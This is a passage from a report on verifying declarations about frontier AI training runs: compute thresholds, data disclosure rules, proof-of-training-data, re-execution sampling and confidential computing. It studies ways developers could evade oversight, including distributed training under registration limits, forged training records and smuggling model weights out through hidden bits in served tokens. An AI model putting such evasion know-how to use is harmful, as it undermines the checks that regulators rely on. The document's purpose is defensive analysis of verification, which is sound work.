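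A slow link between sites no longer rules out joint training as firmly as it once did, because newer methods need less bandwidth. In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections to the model after every step, over connections of 400 gigabits per second or more. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps and then sends a compressed summary of its changes, which the system averages with the others. In theory, this allows large-scale training at less than 100 megabits per second, the speed of a home internet connection.

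In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modelled a developer who uses these methods to avoid the register that Scher and colleagues proposed. The developer keeps every group of chips at or below the register's limit of 16 H100s, connects the groups at 100 megabits per second and trains for about two years. The cheapest arrangements were as follows:

| Compute threshold | Groups of 16 chips | Cost of hardware | Compute that would give an equally good model in one data centre |
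|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last column shows how much model quality is lost by scattering the chips. Sixteen chips have too little memory for a very large model, so the developer must train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. At the 10²⁶ threshold, $3.8 billion of hardware would produce a model that an ordinary data centre could match with about a fifth of the compute. Copies that train separately also diverge, and averaging many of them wastes compute.

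Rahman concludes that distributed training can pass every existing or proposed compute threshold with hardware below every proposed monitoring threshold. The evidence is much better near the lowest compute threshold than near the highest. The largest published run using DiLoCo, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of the lowest threshold and a two-hundredth of the highest. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated them to as many as 250 times more copies. Rahman describes the precise figures above 10²⁶ FLOP as substantially uncertain. A secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP over slow links is therefore a realistic danger, but the feasibility of one at 10²⁶ FLOP is still a projection.

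Watching internet traffic would not help much, because a run above 10²⁵ FLOP would need less than 40 megabits per second at each site, and the developer could disguise the pattern. Rahman has more confidence in chip registers, whistleblowers and a change to the definition of a reportable cluster. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips have slightly less total speed than 16 H100s, so they would not have to be registered. But they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s, and a developer who spreads a run across many sites is short of memory. Rahman would therefore require registration of any cluster that exceeds a limit on either speed or memory. A declaration that lists the exact chip model gives the verifier both figures.

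### What the dates add

Dates are easy to misstate because they can't be checked directly against a serial number or satellite picture. If the specimen's run had lasted 150 days at the same utilisation, it would have used 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and declaring 90 days would have hidden two-fifths of that compute. Other items limit how far a developer can misstate the dates. A run can't begin before its chips arrive, and pre-training must end before the finished model goes on sale. Between those points, the electricity readings show when the machines were busy.

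The form has to define the start and end of a training run. Pre-training may finish in June and post-training in September, possibly on different machines, and a developer who restarts a failed run could honestly give the date of the first attempt or of the restart. Asking for the dates of each phase at each site avoids the problem.

A verifier can also use the dates to decide when to act. An inspector can visit unannounced during the run, when the chips should be in place and working, instead of months later, when the owner may have expanded the cluster or rented it to someone else. Testers can keep the right weeks free for evaluations, as Belfield proposes.

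These details also let investigators ask staff specific questions. Baker and colleagues include interviews and whistleblower programmes among their six layers of verification because inconsistent accounts may reveal a violation. An engineer may not know a run's total compute, but will probably remember being on call for a cluster in the month after the run's declared end. Baker and colleagues consider both methods among the most readily available because they require no new technology, but can't say how effective they would be, since that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

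An unusual duration is informative too. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run that makes commercial sense:

maximum duration = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware efficiency + growth rate of software efficiency + growth rate of spending)

The reasoning is that a very long run achieves less than a shorter one that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money. At recent rates of growth, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months, and the specimen's 90 days is well within that limit. If a developer declared a 12-month run, the verifier might ask whether it was several runs, or whether the cluster was doing something else for much of the year. Under a treaty that slowed progress, the limit would rise to about two years, and a 12-month run would no longer look odd.

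### What the developer gives away

The most serious objection to declaring a location is that it could help an attacker. A spy or saboteur who knows which cluster is training the next model knows where to focus their efforts. The end date may help a thief even more, because the weights are most valuable when training is complete.

Belfield replies that outsiders will increasingly be able to guess where frontier training happens anyway, because a 1 GW cluster would be economical for nothing else. They can often identify the energy source too, from gas turbines on the site or a line to a nearby power station. This argument is convincing for the largest sites but less so for a 140 MW site like the specimen's. Even a perfect picture of a building doesn't show which model is training inside or when the run will finish. Where publication would increase the risk, Belfield would give the full details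 only to trusted bodies.

Between rivals, the verifier may be the party that the developer fears. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cold War superpowers exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases, and argue that if states could accept this for the weapons their survival depended on, they can probably accept it for data centres. The comparison is imperfect because each side could already see most of the other's bases from space, and attacking them risked nuclear retaliation, whereas a cyberattack on a data centre may be hard to trace and carries no such threat. But the precedent shows that states will disclose the position of a valuable target when they get the same information in return. A street address adds little to what a rival's satellites can find at a site of this size, so the sensitive part of the declaration is the link between the site, the model and the date.

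Most of the commercial risk to companies comes from disclosing dates. Belfield notes that competition authorities sometimes treat release dates as sensitive, and that a rival who knew when a run would end might rush to release its own model first. Chip counts and energy sources also give rivals some insight into costs. These concerns fade quickly. A start date is useful to a competitor in the first week of a run, but has little value once customers are using the model.

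## What should a declaration say about training data?

The specimen declaration's only entry on data is a count of 5.2 × 10¹³ tokens. That is enough for the compute formula, but the count would be the same whether the tokens came from newspapers or virus genomes. A fuller entry would also state where the data came from, what they contained and how much was AI-generated. For the specimen, it might look like this.

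| Item | Declared value (invented) |
|---|---|
| Volume | 26 trillion distinct tokens, each used twice |
| Sources | 20 trillion tokens from public datasets, 4 trillion scraped from websites by the developer, 1 trillion licensed, 1 trillion synthetic |
| Sensitive content | 26 billion tokens of biological sequences |
| Synthetic data | 1 trillion tokens, generated by a larger model that the developer keeps in-house |

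The compute formula uses the 52 trillion tokens that the model processed, but the verifier also needs the number of distinct tokens, 26 trillion, to check against the list of sources. If the listed sources contain only 15 trillion tokens in total, the developer has miscounted or left out a source.

Other people can often confirm the sources. A publisher that licensed its archive has the contract, and a website's server logs usually show which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) have visited. If the developer used a public archive and declares the exact version, the verifier can download the same pages and search them. The date of the newest data is also worth declaring because it is easy to test. If a model can describe events after that date without searching the web, it was probably trained on later data.

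Content categories matter when a rule restricts certain data. Belfield gives the example of biological sequences, such as DNA written as strings of letters. Knowing whether a model was trained on them could help a government judge whether it may have dangerous biological abilities. The form should ask for token counts here, because percentages can make a large collection look trivial. For example, the specimen's biological data are only 0.1% of the total.

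The compute total leaves out the compute used to train any larger model whose outputs became training data for the declared model. The synthetic data entry partly fills this gap. If the developer has to identify the larger model, the verifier can ask for its declaration too.

### What the rules require

Since August 2025 the EU has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, in addition to the confidential documentation they keep for the AI Office. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) prescribes the format. For text, the provider ticks one of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion.

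The bands are useless for checking compute, because the specimen would fall in the top band along with much smaller models. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* compares the summaries for eleven models and finds Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 in the same band as SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1,700 times less than the specimen run.

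The rules on sources are more precise in some places than in others. Providers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type they used. In the specimen, the cut-off is 600 billion tokens, so the developer could cover the biological sequences with a general description. For websites they scraped themselves, providers must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* describes the scope of this requirement as unclear. For licensed data, providers need only tick "yes" and the type of media.

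The template is stricter about synthetic data. Providers must name any model on the market that generated the data and give information about any unreleased model of their own that did. Where necessary, they must also describe the unreleased model's training data, so that they cannot avoid the template's other questions by passing data through a second model.

The think tank Open Future wanted exact figures for the size and composition of training data, and complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office accepted broad ranges instead. The Commission chose ranges to protect trade secrets. Commission officials may check that a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether particular works were in the data.

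California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released since 2022, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*. It has no compute threshold. The law firm ECJ counts twelve types of information that developers must post, including who owns the datasets, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain protected works, consumer information or synthetic data.

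An earlier version of California's AB 2013, analysed by Assembly staff, required a description of each dataset. The final law, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, requires only a "high-level summary", in which the number of data points "may be in general ranges". A data point could be a sentence or a whole book, so a verifier could not use even an exact count in the compute formula.

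China's Interim Measures for generative AI require providers to use data from lawful sources. When regulators inspect a provider, it must explain the sources, scale and types of its training data. A technical standard from February 2024 adds numerical tests for illegal and harmful content. Developers should reject any source in which more than 5% of the material fails. People must then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 96% must pass. Developers also screen at least 10% of the data with software, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

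The standard is mainly about what a chatbot might tell the public, but a verifier could also use its method to look for biological data. If one item in a thousand were a biological sequence, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one. But the sample has to come from the data the developer actually used, and a developer with something to hide would offer a cleaner collection.

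### What developers have published

Large developers were slow to comply with the European rule. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that an exhaustive search had found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Two of the three work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has kept searching. The lab's running list in *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80 summaries by early December. The lab found no summary for another 46 models that, in its preliminary view, need one.

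The lab grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness to people trying to enforce their rights. Small European developers with open models get the highest grades. One of Pleias's summaries gets two A+ grades, and the Swiss AI Initiative gets an A and an A+ for its model Apertus. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets C+ and D+, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 gets C and D+, and DeepSeek-V4 gets D+ for both.

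The grades were low because the summaries left out details or stated them vaguely. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had listed the websites it scraped, although the template explicitly requires this. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. Some wrote that they "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether they did.

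The first Californian disclosures were similar. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as general descriptions that don't give details about specific datasets.

European summaries may improve now that the AI Office can impose fines. The Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But even a complete list of contents would not reveal the practices, standards and rationales behind the data, Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. The EU template, for example, does not require providers to explain how they selected data to make a model more capable.

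A high grade shows that a summary is clear and complete, not that it is true. Maynard points out that nobody audits the answers, and that a provider ticks the same box whether it licensed one small collection or nearly all of its training data.

### Testing whether the declared data produced the model

To check a data claim, a verifier needs evidence that connects the dataset to the finished model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named this problem "proof of training data" and proposed a procedure for it:

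1. Before training, the developer calculates a fingerprint of every item in the dataset. It combines these with a random number of its choice to produce another number, called the seed.
2. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which training uses the data.
3. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals.
4. Afterwards, the verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints. It recalculates the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order of the data match.
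5. For each segment between two checkpoints, the verifier samples the declared items and tests whether the model had just trained on them.
6. The verifier re-runs any segment that looks suspicious.

The seed stops a developer from inventing a harmless dataset after the run and claiming that it produced the model. Changing one character in the data completely changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of the training data. The false dataset would have to fit checkpoints from a run that used a different order, and Choi and colleagues argue that nobody could find such a dataset in a practical amount of time.

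The test in step 5 relies on a habit of language models that Choi and colleagues believe nobody had documented before. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it slightly better than comparable text it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. They measure this using the model's loss, a score for how wrong its predictions are:

memorisation of an item = average loss on unseen items − loss on this item

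If the developer trained on an item during a given segment of the run, the model's memorisation of that item should jump between the checkpoint before the segment and the one after it. The jump is missing if the checkpoint is invented.

Choi and colleagues tried the procedure on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 times. They also tested published checkpoints from models with up to 1 billion parameters, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Testing 1% of the data would take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any re-runs. For the specimen, that would occupy the whole cluster for a little over one day.

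The procedure is good at catching developers who declare data they did not use. When Choi and colleagues left 5% of a segment's declared items out of training, the memorisation test could distinguish that segment from one trained on all its declared items.

Undeclared extra data are harder to find and are a greater worry for a safety rule. The memorisation test misses them because the verifier cannot test items it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code to one of the 18 segments, amounting to 5% of that segment and about 0.3% of the whole run. The model's weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it confirmed that the declared data could not have produced the result.

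That result does not apply well to the specimen's biological data. If the developer left those 26 billion tokens off the declaration, trained on them twice, as it did with the rest, and put them all in one of the 18 segments, they would make up less than 2% of that segment, well below the 5% in the experiment. More frequent checkpoints would make data concentrated in this way easier to detect. But if the developer spread the tokens evenly, they would be about 0.1% of every segment, however many checkpoints it saved. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not catch small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations. The procedure can support a declaration's claims about data volume and main sources, but it is weak evidence that a small, forbidden dataset was absent.

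It also fails for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training material during the run, so the developer cannot fingerprint that material in advance. This matters more now than in 2023 because post-training has taken a growing share of compute. The verifier also sees the data, weights and code unless the two sides run the tests on a trusted cluster.

Researchers have since tried to remove the need for that access with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a scheme in which an authority such as a hospital certifies a dataset, and the company running the model attaches a proof to each answer that links the answer to that dataset. This would reassure someone who wants the approved records used, but a treaty verifier would still have to find out what other data the developer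 used.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that proving an entire training run in this way still takes too much computation to be practical. In their narrower proof, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts them. For the operations they measured, a proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking it took less than half a second. The proof doesn't show which data the developer used, but an auditor could choose biological sequences as the test. If the model predicted them much better than its declared data would explain, it was probably trained on some biological sequences.

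Other methods test whether a model was trained on particular texts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, compare the suspect texts with texts known not to be in the model's training data, then select a set of suspect texts in which the share of false identifications stays below a chosen limit. They intend the method for copyright cases, privacy audits and fair testing of models. Its weakness is that the comparison texts may differ from the suspect ones in other ways. If the suspect articles are from 2020 and the comparison articles from 2026, the model may predict the older ones better because its training data included more about 2020, even if it didn't include those articles.

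Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) make a simpler proposal in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. Developers would sign a statement containing fingerprints of the datasets and the dates of the run, and bind it to the exact model file. They have not yet reported any results. A signature would show who made the claim and which model it concerned, but not whether the claim was true.

### What disclosure costs the developer

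Copyright is the most expensive risk. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, several times the estimated cost of the specimen run, to settle a claim by authors over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The ruling therefore depended on where the books came from, and the EU and California require developers to publish a list of sources. A developer with a doubtful source has a strong reason to be vague about it.

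European law is less settled. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, is the first on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's highest court. One of the court's advisers delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026 (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*, 2026), and the judges usually rule some months later. Until they rule, European developers can't be sure how much legal risk a frank summary would create.

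Developers also object that their datasets are valuable in themselves. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, the state's training data law, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also argued that the law was too vague, violated its right to free speech and took its property without compensation. In January 2026, it told the court that enforcing the law would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

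In March, the court refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (Brittain, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*). According to PPC Land, xAI's property claim required it to show that the information it would have to publish was a trade secret, and the judge found its argument too abstract. The law firm Jones Walker cautions that the ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The case is now before a federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute argues in its brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that large companies control information about their systems and that the public needs more of it.

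Major copyright holders made the opposite complaint in March 2025, saying that a draft of the EU's code of practice "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to them (Fortune, 2025). The published summaries support their complaint. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped websites in Anthropic's summary. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for new rules to protect creative works, according to *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (Euronews, 2026).

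The case for secrecy is stronger for licensed data than for scraped data. A publisher that sold a licence already knows about the deal, so naming the publisher in public would mostly inform the developer's competitors. The Commission gives this reason for requiring developers to disclose so little about licensed data. But the owner of a scraped website may not know that a developer used it, and can't object if the declaration leaves the list of domains blank.

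Privacy is another reason not to hand over the data themselves. Anthropic says that training may incidentally involve personal data about people who never registered for its services. Giving a regulator a full copy would create another place from which that data could be stolen. Even a list of fingerprints can reveal something, since anyone with an exact copy of a book could calculate its fingerprint and check whether it is on the list. Choi and colleagues suggest a hash tree, which combines all the fingerprints into one and lets the developer later reveal selected items without revealing the rest.

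A safety verifier needs less of the sensitive information than a rights-holder does. It can work with token counts, types of source, restricted categories, the identity of any parent model and a single fingerprint of the dataset, none of which names a book or a website. The fingerprint still carries some legal risk, because a developer that has declared one can't quietly remove pirated material from the dataset after being sued, and a court could order it to produce the original.

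## Does a verifier need the architecture, code or weights?

A verifier can make good use of a model's active and total parameter counts without seeing how the model works. If the developer left out the active count, the verifier would lose its second way of calculating the compute total, because any token count would match that total for some model size.

The total parameter count is also worth declaring, so that nobody mistakes it for the active count. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, has roughly 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026).

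A verifier can check both the total and active parameter counts from the outside. Weights stored in 16-bit format take two bytes per parameter, so if the specimen uses all its parameters for every token, its weights should fill about 2 terabytes. To check the active count, the verifier can time the model's answers. At two operations per active parameter for each token, one of the specimen's chips could produce at most 500 tokens per second. If the verifier measured 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the model could have no more than 2.5 × 10¹¹ active parameters, and the developer would have overstated the run's compute at least fourfold. Baker and colleagues warn about this kind of overstatement because it could hide chip-hours spent on something else. Timing is less useful against a developer who understates the count, since a slow model may just be running inefficiently.

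A verifier can't tell from a parameter count whether a model obeys a rule about its design. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a ban on frontier models that reason in internal numbers instead of readable text. Two models could have the same parameter count even though one complies with the ban and the other breaks it. To enforce the ban, a verifier would need the architecture or a trustworthy test of it.

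### Why figures cannot prove that a run took place

Suppose the specimen's 100,000 chips spent 90 days training a forbidden model, and the developer declared a harmless one of the same size. The chip count, address, dates and electricity bill would all be true. The developer would have chosen parameter and token counts that fit the compute total.

More detailed statistics don't solve this. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) had one party train a small model under a published plan and submit more than a dozen statistics for every training step, such as the size of the corrections to the weights. The verifier trained a model under the same plan to learn what honest statistics look like. Comparing the submitted statistics with the verifier's own exposed strong tampering with the corrections. But when a cheat copied statistics from genuine training, none of the statistical detectors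 the researchers tried rated the record as more suspicious than an honest one, and only re-running parts of the training exposed the cheating.

Their models had at most 500,000 parameters. The problem is probably no easier with larger models, because a frontier developer has logs from earlier, lawful runs that it could copy.

### Partial re-execution

The idea of re-running pieces comes from proof of learning, a 2021 technique for showing who trained a model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted it to rules on large training runs. The procedure has five steps:

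1. At random moments, software built into each chip takes a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory and records a fingerprint of it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, containing the data in order, the training settings and regular checkpoints, and gives the verifier commitments to these files.
3. The verifier inspects randomly chosen chips and reads their fingerprints. For each one, the developer must identify the transcript of the run that produced it.
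4. The developer brings the files to a trusted cluster, which checks them against the commitments. It then picks segments of the run at random and repeats the training from the checkpoint at the start of each.
5. The cluster compares the resulting weights with the developer's next checkpoint and reports whether they are close enough.

The snapshots have to come at random moments because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. A snapshot of one chip holds only a fragment of the model, but that is enough to identify the run, because the fragment contains millions of numbers and another training run is very unlikely to produce the same ones.

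These snapshots also tie the transcript to the machines. Re-running a segment shows that the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not that the declared chips performed them in the declared months. Without snapshots, the developer in the example above could train the harmless model somewhere else and submit a genuine transcript of that run.

Shavit's sampling formula gives the number of chips to inspect. For a single inspection period, it reduces to:

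chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − share × (1 − e^(−ft)))

Here p is the desired chance of detection, "share" is the fraction of the owner's chips that took part in the forbidden run, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and t is the period in days. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days, so a chip has a 95% chance of taking at least one in a month. If 5,000 of the specimen's 100,000 chips spent that month on a forbidden run, about 4.75% of all the chips would hold evidence. The verifier would need to inspect 48 chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one that holds evidence.

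Choosing segments to re-run works the same way:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − falsified share)ᵏ

where k is the number of segments. If the specimen's developer divided the run into 2,160 one-hour segments and falsified 5% of them, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. If the developer falsified a single hour, the same 59 checks would have less than a 3% chance. Sampling therefore works well against an invented run and poorly against a brief departure from an honest one.

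Shorter segments take much less time to check but require more storage. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need about eight months to repeat 59 one-hour segments of work by 100,000 similar chips. It could repeat 59 one-minute segments in about four days, but the developer would have to save the model every minute. The weights alone would fill about 260,000 terabytes over the run, compared with about 4,300 for hourly checkpoints.

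Nguyen and colleagues reduce the storage needed by having the verifier draw segments while training continues. The developer commits to a batch of checkpoints, learns which ones the verifier has drawn, and deletes the rest. If the specimen's verifier drew once a day, the developer would need room for about 2,900 terabytes of one-minute checkpoints, plus those already drawn. The developer must not know how many draws remain, or it could cheat safely after the last one. Because the other checkpoints are deleted, a verifier who becomes suspicious a year later can't test a different segment.

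### Numerical noise

A verifier who re-runs an honestly declared segment may not get exactly the same result. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and a cluster of 1,000 chips would divide the work differently from one of 100,000. The differences grow with each training step. A verifier can either tolerate this noise or require the developer to eliminate it.

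In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) take the tolerant approach. They repeated honest training on different GPUs to measure how far the corrections to the weights normally vary, then treated anything beyond that range as cheating. None of the cheats they tried succeeded, including one designed to stay inside the range while changing how the model behaved. That attack defeated each of three older methods at least once, including the memorisation test described in the previous section. The checking added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements. They tested the method only on post-training. The people checking a segment can see the data, so the method would need a trusted cluster to protect a developer's secrets.

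Su and colleagues wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest cases when the training set-up stayed fixed, and at most 1.1% when it changed. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of segments tested. If each of 59 segments had an independent 0.5% chance of one, an honest developer would face at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. A single mismatch should therefore lead to a second test before anyone makes an accusation.

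Eliminating the noise avoids false alarms but slows training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. One common way of splitting a large model across chips is much harder to make exact, and the current settings that do so cut communication speed by 64 to 89%. However, Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has published software for exactly repeatable computation in V4, a large production model, supposedly with little slowdown.

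### Forged records

Researchers have beaten the original proof-of-learning check, in some cases with forged records that took less computation than honest training. Shavit's version has to withstand a better-equipped cheater, who has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a forgery than on the run itself. For example, a state hiding a military model might well spend twice as much.

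Making the developer commit to the data and settings before training helps the verifier, because the developer does not yet know what weights will result or when the chips will take their snapshots. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. Both defences are weaker for reinforcement learning, as are the tests of declared data.

Baker and colleagues add that the verifier must examine the code, because someone could cheat with a program that loads results prepared in advance instead of computing them. They suggest requiring training code to follow a standard structure, with separate parts for making predictions, calculating corrections and updating the weights, to leave fewer places to hide a trick. They concede that the known defences are rules of thumb and that someone may find a new attack.

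### Trusted clusters and confidential computing

A trusted cluster has to protect the developer and the verifier from each other. Shavit proposes disconnecting it from all outside networks. But both sides would still have to trust its chips, and Cankaya considers it an unsolved problem to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden modification.

Cankaya's working paper therefore proposes a design in which the two sides never have to trust the same chip. Separate computers from different suppliers repeat the calculation, and the system compares their answers. The secret files never leave the guarded facility, even in encrypted form. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He describes the draft's analysis of possible attacks as underdeveloped and asks specialists to find mistakes in the paper.

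Confidential computing would replace the guarded building with a protected area inside a chip. The chip signs a statement of which program it ran. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a system for checking the fine-tuning of proprietary models. A company records fingerprints of intermediate results as it trains. Later, the protected area checks the stored data against those fingerprints and recomputes a small block of the training. The block is small because protected areas have limited capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judged in April 2026 that the technology was better suited to tasks on a single GPU than to proving what happened in a full frontier run.

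The main weakness of Confidential Computing is that the developer owns the chips. Shavit notes that security specialists generally expect that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so the 2023 proposal includes physical inspections for tampering. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial chip makers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators.

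### Routes that reveal less

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a traffic-recording device where the data centre's internal network meets its external links. Passive splitters, which copy the light in an optical fibre, let the developer confirm that the verifier receives only fingerprints and let the verifier check that nobody has altered them, so neither side has to trust the other's processor.

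The recordings are meant to make it very hard to get the results of a secret run out of the building. They don't directly show what the chips computed. The largest remaining leak is in the answers a model gives to customers. Because checks have to tolerate numerical noise, a developer could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. If all the specimen's chips served a smaller model at 2,000 tokens per second each, they could leak 20 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 2-terabyte model in about nine days. Exactly repeatable computation would prevent most of this leak. The scheme also depends on guards, because the developer could carry a hard drive out of the door.

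Signed training records build on tools that software companies already use. Tan and colleagues list what a developer could sign and attach to a model file:

- the versions of the datasets and the way the developer sampled them;
- the training code and its configuration;
- the supporting software;
- fingerprints of the main training settings, and of the type of chip and its software;
- start and end times, and a fingerprint of the logs.

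This would be a useful format for a declaration because it shows only fingerprints of the more sensitive claims, but the signature doesn't guarantee that those claims are true.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines a signed record with re-execution. The system writes an entry for every update to the model, with fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after. Each entry depends on the previous one, so nobody can change an old entry without breaking the chain. The system also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. On models with up to 2 billion parameters, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory. It reliably caught undeclared additions to the data at the levels known to corrupt a model, which the memorisation test often missed. The fast version relies on a disguised program on the developer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma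 assume that the developer can't copy or imitate it. That assumption is reasonable for a university group competing for a place on a leaderboard, one of the uses they have in mind, but poor for a state.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need for a trusted cluster, but existing ones are slow. Liang and colleagues cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition model. Existing proofs also generally reveal the training procedure, because it is written into the public part of the proof, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the natural place to start, since a developer can train a small add-on and leave the rest of the model fixed.

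Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way around both problems. The developer would train normally, publish fingerprints of intermediate results at every step, and prove only the calculations that an auditor picks afterwards. If 1% of the numbers in a result were wrong, testing 4,605 of them at random would miss the error with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The architecture would stay private, apart from the number of layers and the model's approximate size. They estimate that training a model with 405 billion parameters would cost 2 to 10% more, and that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away. They have not built it, and the design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs across several data centres. A full proof would also need to cover the backward pass of training, and they call proving this at a useful scale the riskiest step in their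 plan.

An operator that does no frontier training might be able to prove it without revealing confidential information. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* presents protocols based on a property that, according to the paper, ordinary use of a model naturally has and frontier training cannot have. A company that only answers customers' questions could use these protocols to show that its data centre is not doing frontier training. The specimen's developer could not use them for the declared run, but could use them for its other sites.

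### What has worked at full scale

No published test has used any of these methods to verify a frontier training run. Liu and Sharma used two GPUs for the largest model they tested. The specimen's model has 500 times as many parameters, and its cluster has 50,000 times as many chips.

| Component | Furthest published demonstration or estimate |
|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable computation | DeepSeek-V4, a large production model, as reported by Cankaya and colleagues |
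| Signed record with replay | Training a model with 2 billion parameters (Liu and Sharma) |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a finished model's test score | Main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters (Liang and colleagues) |
| Zero-knowledge proof of frontier pre-training | Design only (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) |
| Snapshots taken by the chips | One to five years away, by a 2025 estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
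| Recording a cluster's traffic | Software simulation at 39 megabits per second; one ordinary data-centre link carries 100,000 (Cankaya and colleagues) |
| Trusted cluster shared by rival states | Design only (Cankaya) |

Developers already use some of the simpler techniques. They save checkpoints so that they can restart after a breakdown, and they routinely calculate files' fingerprints. The hard part is making all the techniques work together on 100,000 chips when the developer is trying to cheat and the verifier may be trying to steal.

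### Sealed access or parameter counts?

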